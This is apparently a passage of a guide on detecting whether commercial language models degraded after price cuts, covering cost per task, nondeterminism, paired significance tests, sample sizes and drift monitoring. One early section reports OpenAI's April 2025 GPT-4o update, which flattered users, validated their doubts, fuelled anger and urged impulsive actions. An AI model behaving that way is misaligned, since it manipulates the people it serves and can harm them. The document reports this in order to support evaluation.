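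Moon's study shows how a striking early result can disappear. In preliminary runs on one problem, Sonnet 5 sometimes used up its entire output allowance without giving an answer. Before the main study, Moon decided to narrow the claim if this didn't happen again. It didn't happen in any of the main study's 360 calls.

### Behaviour that accuracy misses

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 passed OpenAI's standard tests but made the model behave noticeably worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The update reached ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

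OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update on the basis of these results. It later called this the wrong decision.

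OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A customer who judges a model only by user ratings could make the same mistake, because people may rate an agreeable answer highly even when it is bad advice. OpenAI hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

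The update was unrelated to a price cut, but a customer who had recorded only accuracy would have had no baseline for the behaviour that changed. Several other measures are easy to take on the same panel.

- Valid format is the share of answers that the customer's software can read. A correct answer with a missing bracket may be useless, and the customer then pays for another attempt.
- Refusals need their own count. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, the site of a service that tests commercial models around the clock, records a refusal separately and withholds the score for that session. A stricter safety filter therefore doesn't look like a loss of ability. For the customer, though, a refused task is still unfinished.
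- Answer length can change while accuracy holds. AI Stupid Level expects cheaper serving to affect length and response time first, which fits the longer reasoning that Lian and colleagues found after quantization.
- Invented facts show up when the panel includes questions that the supplied documents can't answer. The tester counts how often the model makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know.
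- Agreement with the user is measurable by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer. The tester counts how many right answers turn wrong.

The last measure would catch a model that gives in on facts, but it might miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o. To catch that, the panel also needs conversations in which the user is angry or describes a rash plan, with a written rule for what counts as a good reply. It is also worth having someone who knows the product read a sample of answers and note anything odd, since that was the only check at OpenAI that detected the problem.

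### Cost per finished task

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 22 percent of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22 percent more over all the tasks, mainly because it used far more reasoning tokens. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on.

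A new model may also split the same text into more tokens. In *Switchcraft* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29 percent more per query, partly because it turned the same input into about twice as many tokens.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the expected cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which combines price, length and reliability in one figure. If half of all attempts fail, the customer needs two attempts on average and pays twice the cost of one.

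Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens, writes 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Ignoring input tokens, an attempt costs 2 cents and a finished task costs 2/0.9 = 2.22 cents. The provider then halves the price, but the answers become 40 percent longer and the success rate falls to 75 percent. An attempt now costs 1.4 cents and a finished task costs 1.4/0.75 = 1.87 cents, so the customer saves 16 percent per finished task instead of 50 percent.

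Someone also has to check each answer to find the failed attempts. If this takes a minute and the employee costs $30 an hour, every attempt costs another 50 cents. A finished task then costs 58 cents before the price cut and 69 cents after it, a 19 percent increase even though the token price halved.

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may fail the same task every time, and more attempts only add to the bill. A safer method is to limit retries and divide total spending, including the cost of failures, by the number of tasks finished. The tester should average over many calls, because Chen and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens could vary by a factor of 9.7 between runs of the same question.

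### Checking that the test can detect a loss

If the scores hold steady after a price cut, the model may be as good as before, or it may have got worse in a way the panel can't detect. A positive control helps to tell which. The tester makes the model worse in a known way, runs the panel and checks that the score falls.

The easiest way to check that the panel can detect a loss in quality is usually to reduce the model's reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), switching off reasoning in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, without changing its weights, lowered its accuracy from 77.1 to 53.0 percent. A useful panel should detect a loss that large.

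The same kind of control can fail on easy tasks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five tasks at different levels of reasoning effort. On one task, the agent succeeded 99 percent of the time at high effort and 47 percent at low effort when it worked from the original bug report. With more structured descriptions of that task, it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. Success rates on four of the five tasks were generally at or near the maximum, so a tester who used only those four could have lowered the agent's reasoning effort and seen almost no difference in its success rate.

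The deliberate loss should also be about as small as the real loss the tester hopes to detect. AI Stupid Level inserted an artificial fall from 100 to 50 into its past results, and its hourly test detected it 22 times out of 22. That is good evidence that the service would detect a collapse, but it doesn't show that the test would detect a 5-point decline. To create a smaller loss, a tester can replace some normal answers with answers from the weakened model. With the Qwen model, replacing a random quarter of the normal answers would lower the score by about 6 points.

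Other measures need their own controls. For example, telling the model to agree with the user should raise the measure of agreement. The tester should run these controls while recording the baseline and keep the answers, because the original model may not be available later.

### Starting without a baseline

A customer who kept no formal baseline may still have old prompts and answers in the product's logs. Resending those prompts gives a rough comparison, provided the logs also show the settings and the customer includes ordinary requests as well as those that led to complaints.

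Dated results from a third party can also serve as a baseline, but only if the later results come from the same tester using the same method. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The scores were 63.7 and 48.8, and they differed because of the evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues also found that 98 percent of the results in their collection don't include the platform that ran the model, so an old leaderboard score may come from a different service than the one the customer uses.

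If the provider still sells an older snapshot, the customer can run the same panel on both versions on the same day. For a model like Luna, which kept its name, this works only if a separate snapshot from before the cut is still available.

If another cloud company sells the same model, comparing scores can show that the two services differ now, but not which one changed or when. They may have differed from the start, because each company can run the weights on its own serving stack. Matching scores don't rule out a change either, because both services may have received the same update.

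For an open-weight model, the customer can run a reference copy at the weights' released precision. This comes closest to recovering a lost baseline, because the files have not changed since release. The customer still has to match the prompt format and settings. Renting the hardware for a few days may be enough to run the panel.

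## How many runs it takes to tell a loss from noise

Suppose a model got 400 of the 500 questions on a customer's panel right before a price cut and 390 right afterwards, so its score fell from 80 to 78 percent. To tell whether the model got worse or the drop was chance, the customer needs to know how much the score varies between runs when nothing has changed.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

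Much of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the serving software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large open-weight Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

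Identical requests can get different answers because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. On a GPU, the order of the additions can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a customer can't control what others send.

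When the researchers switched to kernels that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed inference. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The open-source serving engine SGLang now offers deterministic inference too, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A customer who runs a reference copy of an open-weight model can therefore remove this source of variation, but a customer of a commercial API usually can't.

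Small differences can grow during a long task. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that early rounding differences can change a reasoning model's line of thought and affect its accuracy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs of a coding agent on the same task at temperature zero. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and ended with a patch that broke the code, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

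One study ran 12 setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each setup's best and worst runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably narrow the gap.

### Variation between questions and between runs

A score depends on chance in two ways. The panel contains some questions and not others, and the model happens to answer each one well or badly on that run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the panel as a random sample of all the questions that the customer might have asked, and splits the variance of the average score accordingly:

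variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. The variance between questions measures how much the model's true success rate varies across questions. The variance between runs comes from questions that the model gets right only some of the time. For a question with success rate *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if the model gets the question right half the time and zero if it always gets it right.

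Repeating each question reduces only the variance between runs, while adding questions reduces both that and the variance between questions. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

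Using the same panel of questions before and after the price cut reduces noise, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Some variation between questions remains if the model has changed, since the change may hurt some questions more than others. If the model hasn't changed, only the variation between runs can move the score.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of more than 100,000 pairs of models, found that variation between runs is usually the larger part of the noise that remains after comparing two models question by question, so repeating runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to give a significant result if the tester compares only their total scores from single runs. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many repeats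 as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of the variation between runs. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60 percent of the time and another right 40 percent of the time. At temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This replaces the variation between runs with variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. The lower temperature can also change the ability the customer wants to measure. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 percent of its tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. It is safer to test at the temperature the product uses.

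### Error bars for a score and for a difference

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. If each answer is either right or wrong and each question is run once, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the fraction of answers that are right and *n* is the number of questions. With 500 questions and a score of 80 percent, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

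A customer who kept only the two totals has to combine their standard errors. The unpaired standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2.6 points for scores of 80 and 78 percent, which is larger than the observed fall of 2 points.

A customer who saved every answer can estimate the change more precisely by comparing the two runs question by question. Suppose that, of 500 answers, 30 went from right to wrong, 20 went from wrong to right and the rest kept their grade. With *b* losses and *c* gains on *n* questions, the paired standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, which here is √49.8/500, or 1.4 points. The 2-point fall is 1.4 standard errors, still short of the 1.96 that testers conventionally require. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8.

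If the model answered each of the 500 questions several times, the tester averages its scores on each question before and after the price cut, then subtracts one average from the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 500 differences divided by √500. Counting every repeat as a separate question would make the standard error too small.

Published comparisons often include only total scores. Wang's rule of thumb for these cases is that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, two models that score around 80 percent on 500 questions need to be about 3.5 points apart before the gap is unlikely to be noise.

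### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the 50 answers whose grade changed, because the 450 that kept their grade don't help to decide whether the model got worse. If the model is as good as before, each changed answer is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 30 or more of the 50 will be losses about 10 percent of the time. That probability is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally large improvements, is 20 percent. For the one-sided result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, at least 32 of the 50 changes would have had to be losses.

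In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the one-sided test to compressed models. When they reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 questions, 1.3 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong. In a 4-bit version, 12.6 percent switched and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Running the model with an 8-bit KV cache lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but the p-value was about 0.00002. The same fall would have been borderline if compared with the unpaired standard error.

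They also detected a loss of 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for it is weaker because the p-value was 0.025 and they had run three tests on each of 17 variants.

Kübler and colleagues disagree with Dutta and colleagues about flips. An 8-bit version of the Llama model changed 8.7 percent of its answers with no loss of accuracy, while the version with the 8-bit cache changed 9.0 percent and got worse. Counting flips would not have distinguished the two cases, because the totals were nearly the same. A customer who wants an exact replacement may still care about flips, but showing that the model got worse requires losses to outnumber gains by more than chance would explain.

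McNemar's test also assumes that chance affects the model's answer to each question independently. A server fault can break this assumption by spoiling many answers in the same run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a paired test on one run of each system may describe those two runs correctly without showing that the systems differ. This is another reason to spread the runs over several days, both before and after the suspected change.

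### Related questions

Questions can also be related by their content. If a panel asks five questions about each of 100 contracts, a model that misreads one contract may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, where the five answers always change together, the panel gives only as much information as 100 independent questions. The standard error is then √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large, so the 1.4 points in the example become 3.2.

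Real panels fall in between. Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

To correct for related questions, the tester takes each question's before-and-after difference, subtracts the average difference and adds up the results within each group of related questions. The tester then squares the group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides it by the number of questions to get the standard error. McNemar's test doesn't make this correction, so it can produce a false alarm on a panel of related questions.

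### The smallest loss a panel can catch

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would usually catch:

minimum detectable effect = (*z* for significance + *z* for power) × standard error

Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, 80 percent power requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the *z* values 1.96 and 0.84. The 500-question panel has a paired standard error of 1.4 points, so the test would detect a 4-point fall about 80 percent of the time. It would detect a 2-point fall only about 29 percent of the time.

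Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions a test needs. The table assumes a starting score of 80 percent, one run per question and 80 percent power. For the paired test, it also assumes 10 percent of answers switch between right and wrong.

| True fall | Questions per version, unpaired | Questions, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,000 | about 310 |
| 2 points | about 6,300 | about 1,950 |
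| 1 point | about 25,000 | about 7,800 |

To detect a loss half as large, the customer needs a panel four times as large. A customer who cares only about losses can decide in advance to use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about a fifth fewer questions.

Few customers have 1,950 questions, so most will have to repeat the ones they have. How much that helps depends on where the variation comes from. In the 500-question example, the variance of the differences is about 0.10. Suppose the model's randomness contributes 0.04 before the price cut and another 0.04 after it, and the remaining 0.02 comes from the change affecting some questions more than others. Running the panel five times before and five times after would lower the minimum detectable effect from 4.0 to 2.4 points. Running 2,500 different questions once before and once after, which takes the same number of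 calls, would lower it to 1.8 points.

If the customer ran the panel only once before the price cut, running it five times afterwards lowers the minimum detectable effect to 3.3 points, and no number of later runs can bring it below 3.1. It is therefore worth running the baseline several times while the old model is still available.

Coding agents are expensive to test, and even large sets of tasks need many repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with the run-to-run variation typical of their setups, detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 SWE-bench tasks takes 9 full runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures apply only to those 500 tasks. To generalise to other tasks, the tester also has to allow for the variation between tasks.

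Dropping questions whose grade hardly ever changes saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 that it either always or never got right. The remaining questions, little more than half the panel, contained 2,116 of the 2,472 answers that switched in the 4-bit version. The other 356 switches were on questions whose grade had never changed in the ten runs, so a few of those are worth keeping. The shortened panel also needs a fresh baseline because its questions were chosen by their results.

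### What 21 tasks can show about GPT-5.5

In May 2026, after reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had got worse, the website Stet compared the model's results from 5 May and 18 May. On both dates, the model attempted the same 21 programming tasks from one open-source project at high reasoning effort (Stet, *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools*, 2026).

It solved 18 tasks according to automatic tests, down from 19. It produced 12 solutions equivalent to the human developers' own, down from 14. An AI reviewer approved 7 solutions, down from 8, although the average rating it gave rose from 2.70 to 2.86. The cost per task hardly changed.

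Stet described this as "a real directional regression" in the three counts, but not a broad collapse in quality. The counts did fall, but a fall of one task is no evidence of a regression, because McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 1 however the individual tasks moved. On equivalence, the model lost four tasks and gained two, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 69 percent of the time. If all six changes had been losses, the p-value would have been 0.03.

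The usual formulas are only approximate with so few tasks, but they show that the test could reliably detect only a large loss. The share of equivalent solutions fell by 9.5 points with a standard error of 11.5, so the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 13. The minimum detectable effect is about 32 points, a drop from 14 equivalent solutions to about 7. Reliably detecting a true loss of 9.5 points would take about 240 tasks, assuming the same share of tasks changed outcome. At Stet's $6.54 per task, each run would cost about $1,600. Even then, results from a single project would be weak evidence about other kinds of code.

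The check makes a sudden collapse on this kind of work unlikely, because a model that could suddenly solve only half of the tasks would have stood out. It also provides leads for further testing. Stet noticed that the newer solutions often passed the tests but missed requirements the tests didn't cover, and its clearest example was a task about handling many subscriptions at once. Someone could rerun that task ten times. If the model succeeded half the time, one success on 5 May and one failure on 18 May would be unremarkable. If it failed every time, luck would be a less convincing explanation, though Stet's single earlier success doesn't show how often the model used to succeed.

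### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Stet's 21 tasks are too few to show whether GPT-5.5 got worse or stayed the same. A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models, so a provider could seem to prove that its cheaper model is just as good by testing it on very few questions.

To show that a model is still good enough, the customer has to assume that it isn't until the data show otherwise. In a non-inferiority test, the customer sets a margin, which is the smallest loss that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out a loss that large. In the 500-question example, the estimated loss is 2 points, and adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 4.3 points. The model therefore passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. The customer should choose the margin before seeing the results, to avoid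 the temptation to pick one that gives the desired answer.

An equivalence test also checks that the model hasn't improved by more than the margin. Testers usually run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, which is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The table shows how to interpret significance and the margin together when the customer has chosen a margin of 3 points.

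| Questions | Losses and gains | Fall, with 90% interval | What the customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 and 20 | 2.0 (−0.3 to 4.3) | Too little data to decide |
| 2,000 | 100 and 100 | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2) | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| 2,000 | 120 and 80 | 2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) | The model got worse, perhaps by more than the margin |
| 5,000 | 300 and 200 | 2.0 (1.3 to 2.7) | The model got worse, but by less than the margin |

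A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin that a test treats as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but the largest was 4.8 points and the test's margin was 10. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used a margin of 5 points on 635 items, which separated the models more clearly. GPT-5.3-chat, with some additional software, passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best setup with GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12. Each setup ran only once, so the test didn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

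Companies that release compressed models rarely set a margin, the largest difference from the original that they would count as negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly so, and found that none came with a margin set in advance. The claims may still be true, but readers have no standard to check them against.

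A customer can often set the margin by comparing the money saved per task with the cost of fixing a failure. If the price cut saves 4 cents per task and each additional failure costs $2 to fix, a 2-point loss cancels the saving. If 10 percent of answers change but the model is no worse overall, a test needs about 1,550 questions to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 2-point loss. If the model has lost 1 point, the test needs about 6,200 questions for the same chance, because it must distinguish a 1-point loss from a 2-point loss.

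The number of questions needed depends more on the share of answers that change than on how hard the questions are. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models and found that the median share was 14 percent on the exam questions of MMLU but only 4.8 percent on GPQA, a harder science test. For a 2-point margin, those shares require 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA. These numbers give 80 percent power only for a one-sided test. Singh presents them as giving the same power for an equivalence test, but that test is two-sided and would succeed about 60 percent of the time. The one-sided test is enough for a buyer who wouldn't mind an improvement.

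These error rates apply to a single comparison that the customer planned in advance, so a customer who repeats the test every week will get more false alarms.

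## Repeating a benchmark over time without false alarms

A customer who tests an unchanged model every day for 30 days, each time at the 5 percent level, has about a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Each test has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing, so the chance that 30 independent tests all find nothing is 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. The customer would get 1.5 false alarms a month on average. Testing 25 models on three sets of tasks every day would produce about 110 a month.

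Most customers compare each day's results with the same baseline, so their tests aren't independent. If the baseline is a single run, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 51 percent, but the alarms tend to come in groups. If the model happened to do well in the baseline run, it will seem worse on many later days, and the customer may mistake five alarms in a month for separate evidence of a decline.

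Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same model ten times on 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. The scores ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent, and 10 of the 45 pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. Comparing each run with the previous one and treating a 3-point fall as a regression would have produced two false alarms in nine comparisons. A paired test flagged none of the pairs.

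Until 13 September 2026, the hourly test run by AI Stupid Level, a public tracker, reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10 percent, without checking whether the fall was significant. It also cut answers off at 500 tokens. The site has since retracted all 446 incidents from that test, according to its page *How we test AI models and detect drift*. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns that frequent false alarms lead to "alarm fatigue", in which people stop responding to alerts.

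### Fewer looks and stricter thresholds

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to compare results less often. Before collecting any data, the tester decides how many days each comparison window will last and how large a change will count. With three ten-day windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 percent at the 5 percent significance level and 3 percent at the 1 percent level. Averaging ten daily runs also reduces the run-to-run part of the standard error to about a third.

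The disadvantage is delay. If the model gets worse on the second day of a window, the customer finds out more than a week later. If its score drops 4 points halfway through, the window's average falls by only 2.

A tester who wants daily results can use a stricter threshold instead. Dividing 5 percent by 30 looks gives a threshold of 0.17 percent per look, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. A change has to reach 3.1 standard errors rather than 1.96 to trigger an alarm, and the panel needs about twice as many questions to detect the same loss with the same power.

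A tester can also reduce false alarms by treating the first alarm only as a reason to run a larger test. The tester then judges the model on the new answers alone, because the old ones may have triggered the alarm by chance.

### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell ordinary variation from a fault. To use one for a benchmark, the tester plots each score on a chart with a line at the baseline average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If daily scores follow a bell curve, about one in 370 scores from an unchanged model will fall outside the limits by chance.

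Arnob's ten runs averaged 83.9 percent with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, which puts the limits at about 79 and 89 percent. Every run falls between them. Ten runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, so 20 or 30 baseline runs would give more reliable limits.

The limits should come from the spread of repeated runs. The usual formula for the standard error of one score gives 3.0 points for Arnob's test, nearly twice the spread Arnob observed. The formula gives a larger figure because it includes variation between questions, which doesn't affect a fixed panel. Limits based on it would run from 75 to 93, too wide to detect many real losses.

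Even with good limits, control charts are slow to detect small changes because each day's result is checked separately. After a lasting fall of one standard deviation, it takes an average of 44 daily results for one to cross a limit.

### CUSUM

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small lasting falls sooner by adding up the evidence from day to day. The tester starts with *S* = 0 and updates it after each run:

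*S* = max(0, *S* + shortfall − *k*)

The shortfall is the baseline score minus the day's score. The allowance *k* is usually half the fall that the tester wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary bad days from adding up. The tester raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a level *h*. Because *S* can't go below zero, a series of good days can't offset a later fall.

Suppose the baseline score is 80, the daily standard deviation is 2 points, *k* is 1 and *h* is 8. The model's score falls by about 2 points after day 4.

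| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 81 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 79 | 77 | 78 | 79 | 76 | 77 |
| Shortfall | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The alarm comes on day 10. A control chart would not have raised one, because no score fell below its lower limit of 74. *S* was last at zero on day 3, which suggests roughly when the fall began.

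With these settings, a lasting 2-point fall triggers an alarm after about 8 days on average, and an unchanged model triggers a false alarm about every 340 days. Raising *h* to 10 lengthens the delay to about 10 days but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the model's true average is 79 and the tester recorded 80, the shortfall averages 1 point a day even if the model hasn't changed. That cancels the allowance, and false alarms come about every 27 days instead of every 340. A baseline from a single run, with a standard deviation of 2 points, could easily be wrong by 1 point.

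### Tests that let the tester stop at any time

McNemar's test assumes that the tester decided in advance how much data to collect. Someone who keeps adding runs to such a test until the p-value drops below 5 percent will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model hasn't changed. Sequential tests keep the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen level no matter when the tester checks the results or stops.

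One kind of test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar. Each time an answer changes between right and wrong, the tester bets a fifth of the money that it went from right to wrong. The money grows by 20 percent if the bet wins and shrinks by 20 percent if it loses. If the model hasn't got worse, changes from right to wrong are no more likely than changes from wrong to right, so the tester can't expect to make money. The chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a tester who raises an alarm only at $20 has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, even after looking every day for years.

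In the earlier 500-question example, 30 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, which wasn't a significant difference. Betting on those 50 answers would turn the dollar into 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰ = $2.74. A second run with the same result would bring it to about $7.50, and a third to $20.50, which is enough for an alarm.

Each new run needs its own baseline run. Comparing every later run with a single baseline would count a lucky correct answer in that baseline as a new loss each day.

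The size of the bet also affects whether the test detects a decline. Betting a fifth of the money works well when 60 percent of the changes are losses, but at 55 percent the money doesn't grow over time, and the test may never detect the decline. The tester can bet less, or adjust the bet as results come in, as long as each bet depends only on earlier answers.

### Why a known date gives a stronger test

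A price cut gives the tester a date to check. A customer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna daily from its launch could compare the three weeks before its price cut with the three weeks after in a single test, using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

Without a date for the suspected change, the tester has to try every possible day and pick the one with the largest difference before and after. Even an unchanged model will have some day that looks like a turning point. The tester therefore has to raise the threshold to roughly 3 standard errors, and needs nearly twice as many questions to detect the same loss.

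This advantage disappears if the customer notices a dip first and then looks for an announcement that matches it, since there will usually be one. The customer should write down the date and the length of both windows before looking at the scores.

The provider may have changed the serving stack before or after it cut the price. If a 4-point loss begins ten days into a 20-day window, the window's average falls by only 2 points. Running a CUSUM continuously alongside the planned test can help find changes on other dates.

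### LiveNerf's test of Claude Opus 5.5

LiveNerf is an open-source project that tests the common complaint that new models impress people for a week or two and then get worse. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes 34 consecutive days of testing, from 24 September to 27 October. The tests began about two and a half days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

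NinjaHawk started with 2,336 questions from public science, mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks and asked each one four times. The model got about 93 percent right on the first attempt. It got roughly 97 percent of the questions either right every time or wrong every time, so those questions would be little help in detecting a small change. NinjaHawk kept a panel of 78 questions and ran them and a control set of 12 every day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It used the same Claude Code version, prompts, grading and settings each time.

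The first ten days served as the baseline. These were new runs, not the ones used to choose the questions, so regression to the mean doesn't distort the comparison.

| Ten-day window | Median tokens per answer | Accuracy | Change in accuracy, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (baseline) | 588 | 58.4% | – |
| Second | 606 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Third | 594 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

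Neither change met the threshold that NinjaHawk had set in advance. The minimum detectable effect was about 6.6 points per window, so the model could have got somewhat worse without the test detecting it. For the last window, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 2.0.

A one-point change on this panel corresponds to a much smaller change in ordinary use, because NinjaHawk chose borderline questions. If a change to the model cut the odds of a right answer by a quarter, the panel's score would fall from 58 to about 51 percent, which LiveNerf would probably detect. The same change would hardly affect the score on easy questions.

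Many of the panel's questions turned out to be faulty. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, including two that the project later excluded, and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. This is a side effect of the screening, because a model can alternate between right and wrong when a question has two defensible answers as well as when it is hard. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gets worse may score higher.

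If the 38 doubtful questions gave no information about quality, a 6.6-point fall on the whole panel would require a fall of more than 12 points on the sound ones. NinjaHawk kept the questions in the panel, published the problems and separately analyzed their effect. Dropping questions after seeing the scores would have let it choose the result. The review would have been more useful before the baseline began.

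NinjaHawk extended the project from 30 to 45 days, so it would end on 7 November. The window covering days 31 to 45 was still running at the time of the report.

LiveNerf always runs the same version of Claude Code, so a lasting fall in its scores would point to a change on Anthropic's side, such as in the weights, the serving stack or a setting that Anthropic controls from its servers. For the same reason, the project would miss a loss caused by a Claude Code update. It also doesn't directly test coding or long conversations.

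### Token counts as a sign of reduced effort

NinjaHawk also ran three positive controls. Two lowered the reasoning effort from high, and the third replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5.

| Change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | about −23% |

If the margins are standard errors, as they are in the daily results, none of the three drops in accuracy is significant even at the 5 percent level. NinjaHawk concludes that the accuracy test couldn't reliably tell the two models apart, so it can't rule out such a swap.

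The ten-day windows contain more data than these controls and have a standard error of 1.8 points. At NinjaHawk's threshold of 99 percent confidence, a window would very probably detect a loss as large as the one at low effort, but it would detect the smaller losses from medium effort or Opus 5 less than half the time.

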